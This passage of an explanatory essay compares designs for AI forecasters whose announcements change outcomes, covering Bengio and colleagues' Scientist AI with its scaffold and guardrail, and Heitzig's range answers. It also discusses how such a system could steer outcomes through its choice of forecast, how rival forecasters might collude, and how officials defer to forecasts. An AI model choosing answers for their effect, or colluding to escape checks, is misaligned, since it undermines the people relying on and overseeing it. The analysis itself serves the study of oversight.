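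Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users before the chatbot could seriously harm them all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They expect C_bad to be modest because nothing in the training directs it towards the dangerous predictors.

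The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But real errors often share a cause, and a predictor that wrongly trusted one source could make thousands of related mistakes at once. Nobody can directly compute either C_bad or R_shell. A search that found many dangerous predictors would refute a low estimate, but finding none would not prove the estimate correct. The argument also works better for disasters that need many coordinated errors than for harms that a single bad forecast could cause, such as the collapse of a fragile truce.

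Bengio and colleagues leave a good deal out of scope:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and gaps in the data that hide a danger
- people who use an honest predictor to do harm
- data or starting assumptions that someone has rigged
- questions designed to trick the system
- agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors that interact
- knowledge inside the predictor that it cannot put into words

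The first two may be the most serious for oversight, since a government can misuse an accurate forecast and be misled by an inaccurate one. The design is also a list of requirements rather than a finished system. Bengio and colleagues have not given a complete method for turning ordinary text into records that separate facts from statements.

### Who breaks the tie

When several forecasts are self-consistent, Scientist AI's predictor only estimates what would follow from announcing each one. Separate code, which the designers call the scaffold, chooses between them using explicit criteria that outsiders can audit. One permitted criterion is the lowest predicted harm. By this criterion, the scaffold would choose the forecast of 15 per cent for the nervous armies if the designers had defined harm as the collapse of the truce.

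A government might instead define harm as a surprise attack on its unprepared troops. If such an attack is more likely while its guns are in storage, the same code with the same predictor would announce a forecast of 85 per cent. Both forecasts would be honest, but the scaffold would have picked each one for its effect. The system as a whole therefore steers towards a goal that its designers wrote down, even though the predictor doesn't steer.

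A criterion for choosing forecasts can also decide the outcome even if it does not refer to outcomes. For the peacekeepers who deploy only if the forecast reaches 50 per cent, no forecast is self-consistent, so the scaffold may publish the one that comes closest to being right. A forecast of 49 per cent leaves the risk at 70 per cent and is wrong by 21 points, while a forecast of 50 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent and is wrong by 30. The scaffold therefore publishes 49, the peacekeepers do not deploy, and 70 truces in a hundred collapse instead of 20. The guardrail does not block the forecast, because publishing nothing would also have left the risk at 70 per cent. An auditor could easily approve a rule to publish the most accurate forecast available without noticing that, in this case, it leads to 50 more collapses per hundred truces.

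*AI Safety* leaves these decisions to people, who define the unacceptable harms, the risk thresholds and the cases that need human approval. It also adds independent checks around the predictor, so that a person can review doubtful actions. Bengio and colleagues admit that defining harm well is very difficult, but argue that the definition need not be perfect, because training never optimises the predictor against it. That is an advantage over an AI that pursues a goal directly, but it does not help people who suffer from something the definition leaves out, such as the villagers whom a buffer zone would displace.

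### Answering with a range

Heitzig proposes that the system report a range, determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that it doesn't have to break the tie.

Heitzig requires the range to contain exactly the chances that could result when readers narrow it down and act on any part of it. A rule that only required the result to fall inside the range would be too weak, because "0 to 100 per cent" would always pass. Several ranges may meet Heitzig's standard, so the system reports the smallest. Heitzig proves that a smallest answer always exists, although it may be a scattered set of values unless the rule requires an unbroken range.

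To find the range for the nervous armies, the system starts from the risk if it gives no answer, which is 30 per cent. Announcing 30 would lead to a risk of 27, announcing 27 would lead to 25, and repeating this step gives 22, 20 and so on, approaching 14.6. The system therefore answers "15 to 30 per cent". This shortcut works if a higher forecast never lowers the risk, and if the reaction to a range always stays within the range of reactions to its individual values.

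The peacekeepers who send more observers as the forecast rises do not meet the first of these conditions, but the general method still works. If a range provokes no unusual reaction, the method gives a forecast of "32 to 80 per cent". The risk is 80 per cent if nobody warns the peacekeepers and 32 per cent if someone tells them it is 80. This range is more informative than the single self-consistent forecast of 50 per cent because it shows how much a response could lower the risk.

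The range for the nervous armies leaves out 85 per cent, although announcing 85 per cent would also prove correct. Heitzig's even-handed variant includes every self-consistent forecast and gives "15 to 85 per cent". Somebody other than the system has to choose between the two versions, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision".

Somebody also has to estimate the starting point, which is the risk without an answer, and a small difference in that estimate can change which range is smaller. If the risk were 49 per cent, the smaller range would be 15 to 49. If it were 51, the smaller range would be 51 to 85. An office that publishes every month never observes this risk. If it refused to answer one month, the armies might take the refusal as a bad sign, so the risk could be much higher than if the office had never existed. Heitzig lists a related problem as unsolved, that of estimating reactions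 to all the announcements that the system evaluates but never makes.

People may also react to vagueness itself. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. A forecast of 10, 80 or 90 per cent would be accurate once she heard it, and with no forecast her chance is 40 per cent. A wide range unsettles her, which moves her chance back towards 40 per cent. The smallest answer then consists of a continuous range from 10 to about 26 per cent and separate values above it. The even-handed answer is "10 to 90 per cent", which gives her a chance of about 41 per cent if she hears it.

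Whoever reads a range has to turn it into a decision. Suppose each of two commanders moves his guns forward if he thinks the risk of war is above 25 per cent. Given a forecast of 15 to 30 per cent, he cannot tell whether the risk is above his threshold, and he must also guess how the other commander will read the forecast. A range of 15 to 85 per cent is worse. If both commanders prepare for the top of that range, the risk rises to about 85 per cent, and the published forecast still looks correct. Publishing a range leaves the choice between peace and war to two frightened commanders, each deciding separately.

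A guardrail can use a range more easily. It allows the action if the whole range lies below the threshold, blocks it if the whole range lies above, and leaves the decision to a person if the range crosses the threshold. Heitzig suggests a three-way rule like this for Scientist AI, based on the upper end of the range. The ranges could also replace the scaffold's criteria for breaking ties, but the scaffold would have to change because it releases a single answer.

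Neutrality makes most sense when the people receiving the forecast disagree about what result would be good. It is harder to defend in an office that exists to keep a truce. If everybody involved wants to avoid war, a rule that explicitly favours a 15 per cent chance of war over an 85 per cent chance seems better than one that treats them as equally good.

### What each design removes

The table sets the designs against the four conditions for control, supposing that each works as its designers hope.

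| Design | Does the answer affect the outcome? | Is more than one answer open? | Does the forecaster pick it for its effect? | Can people still defer unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Yes, when people read it | No | No | Yes |
| Competing forecasters | Yes | Not for the option taken | No, unless they collude | Yes, if the rivals share the same faults |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Yes, but the scaffold chooses | No, though the scaffold may | Yes |
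| Range | Yes | No, once someone has set the rule | No | Less easily |

All four designs try to stop the forecaster from choosing an answer for its effect, but they do little to reduce officials' deference to the forecast. Competing forecasters give the office a second opinion, though two versions of one model may make the same mistakes. A range is harder to simply obey because it doesn't specify an action. But an official could issue a standing order to act on the highest figure, and the estimate of the starting point would then determine what the office did.
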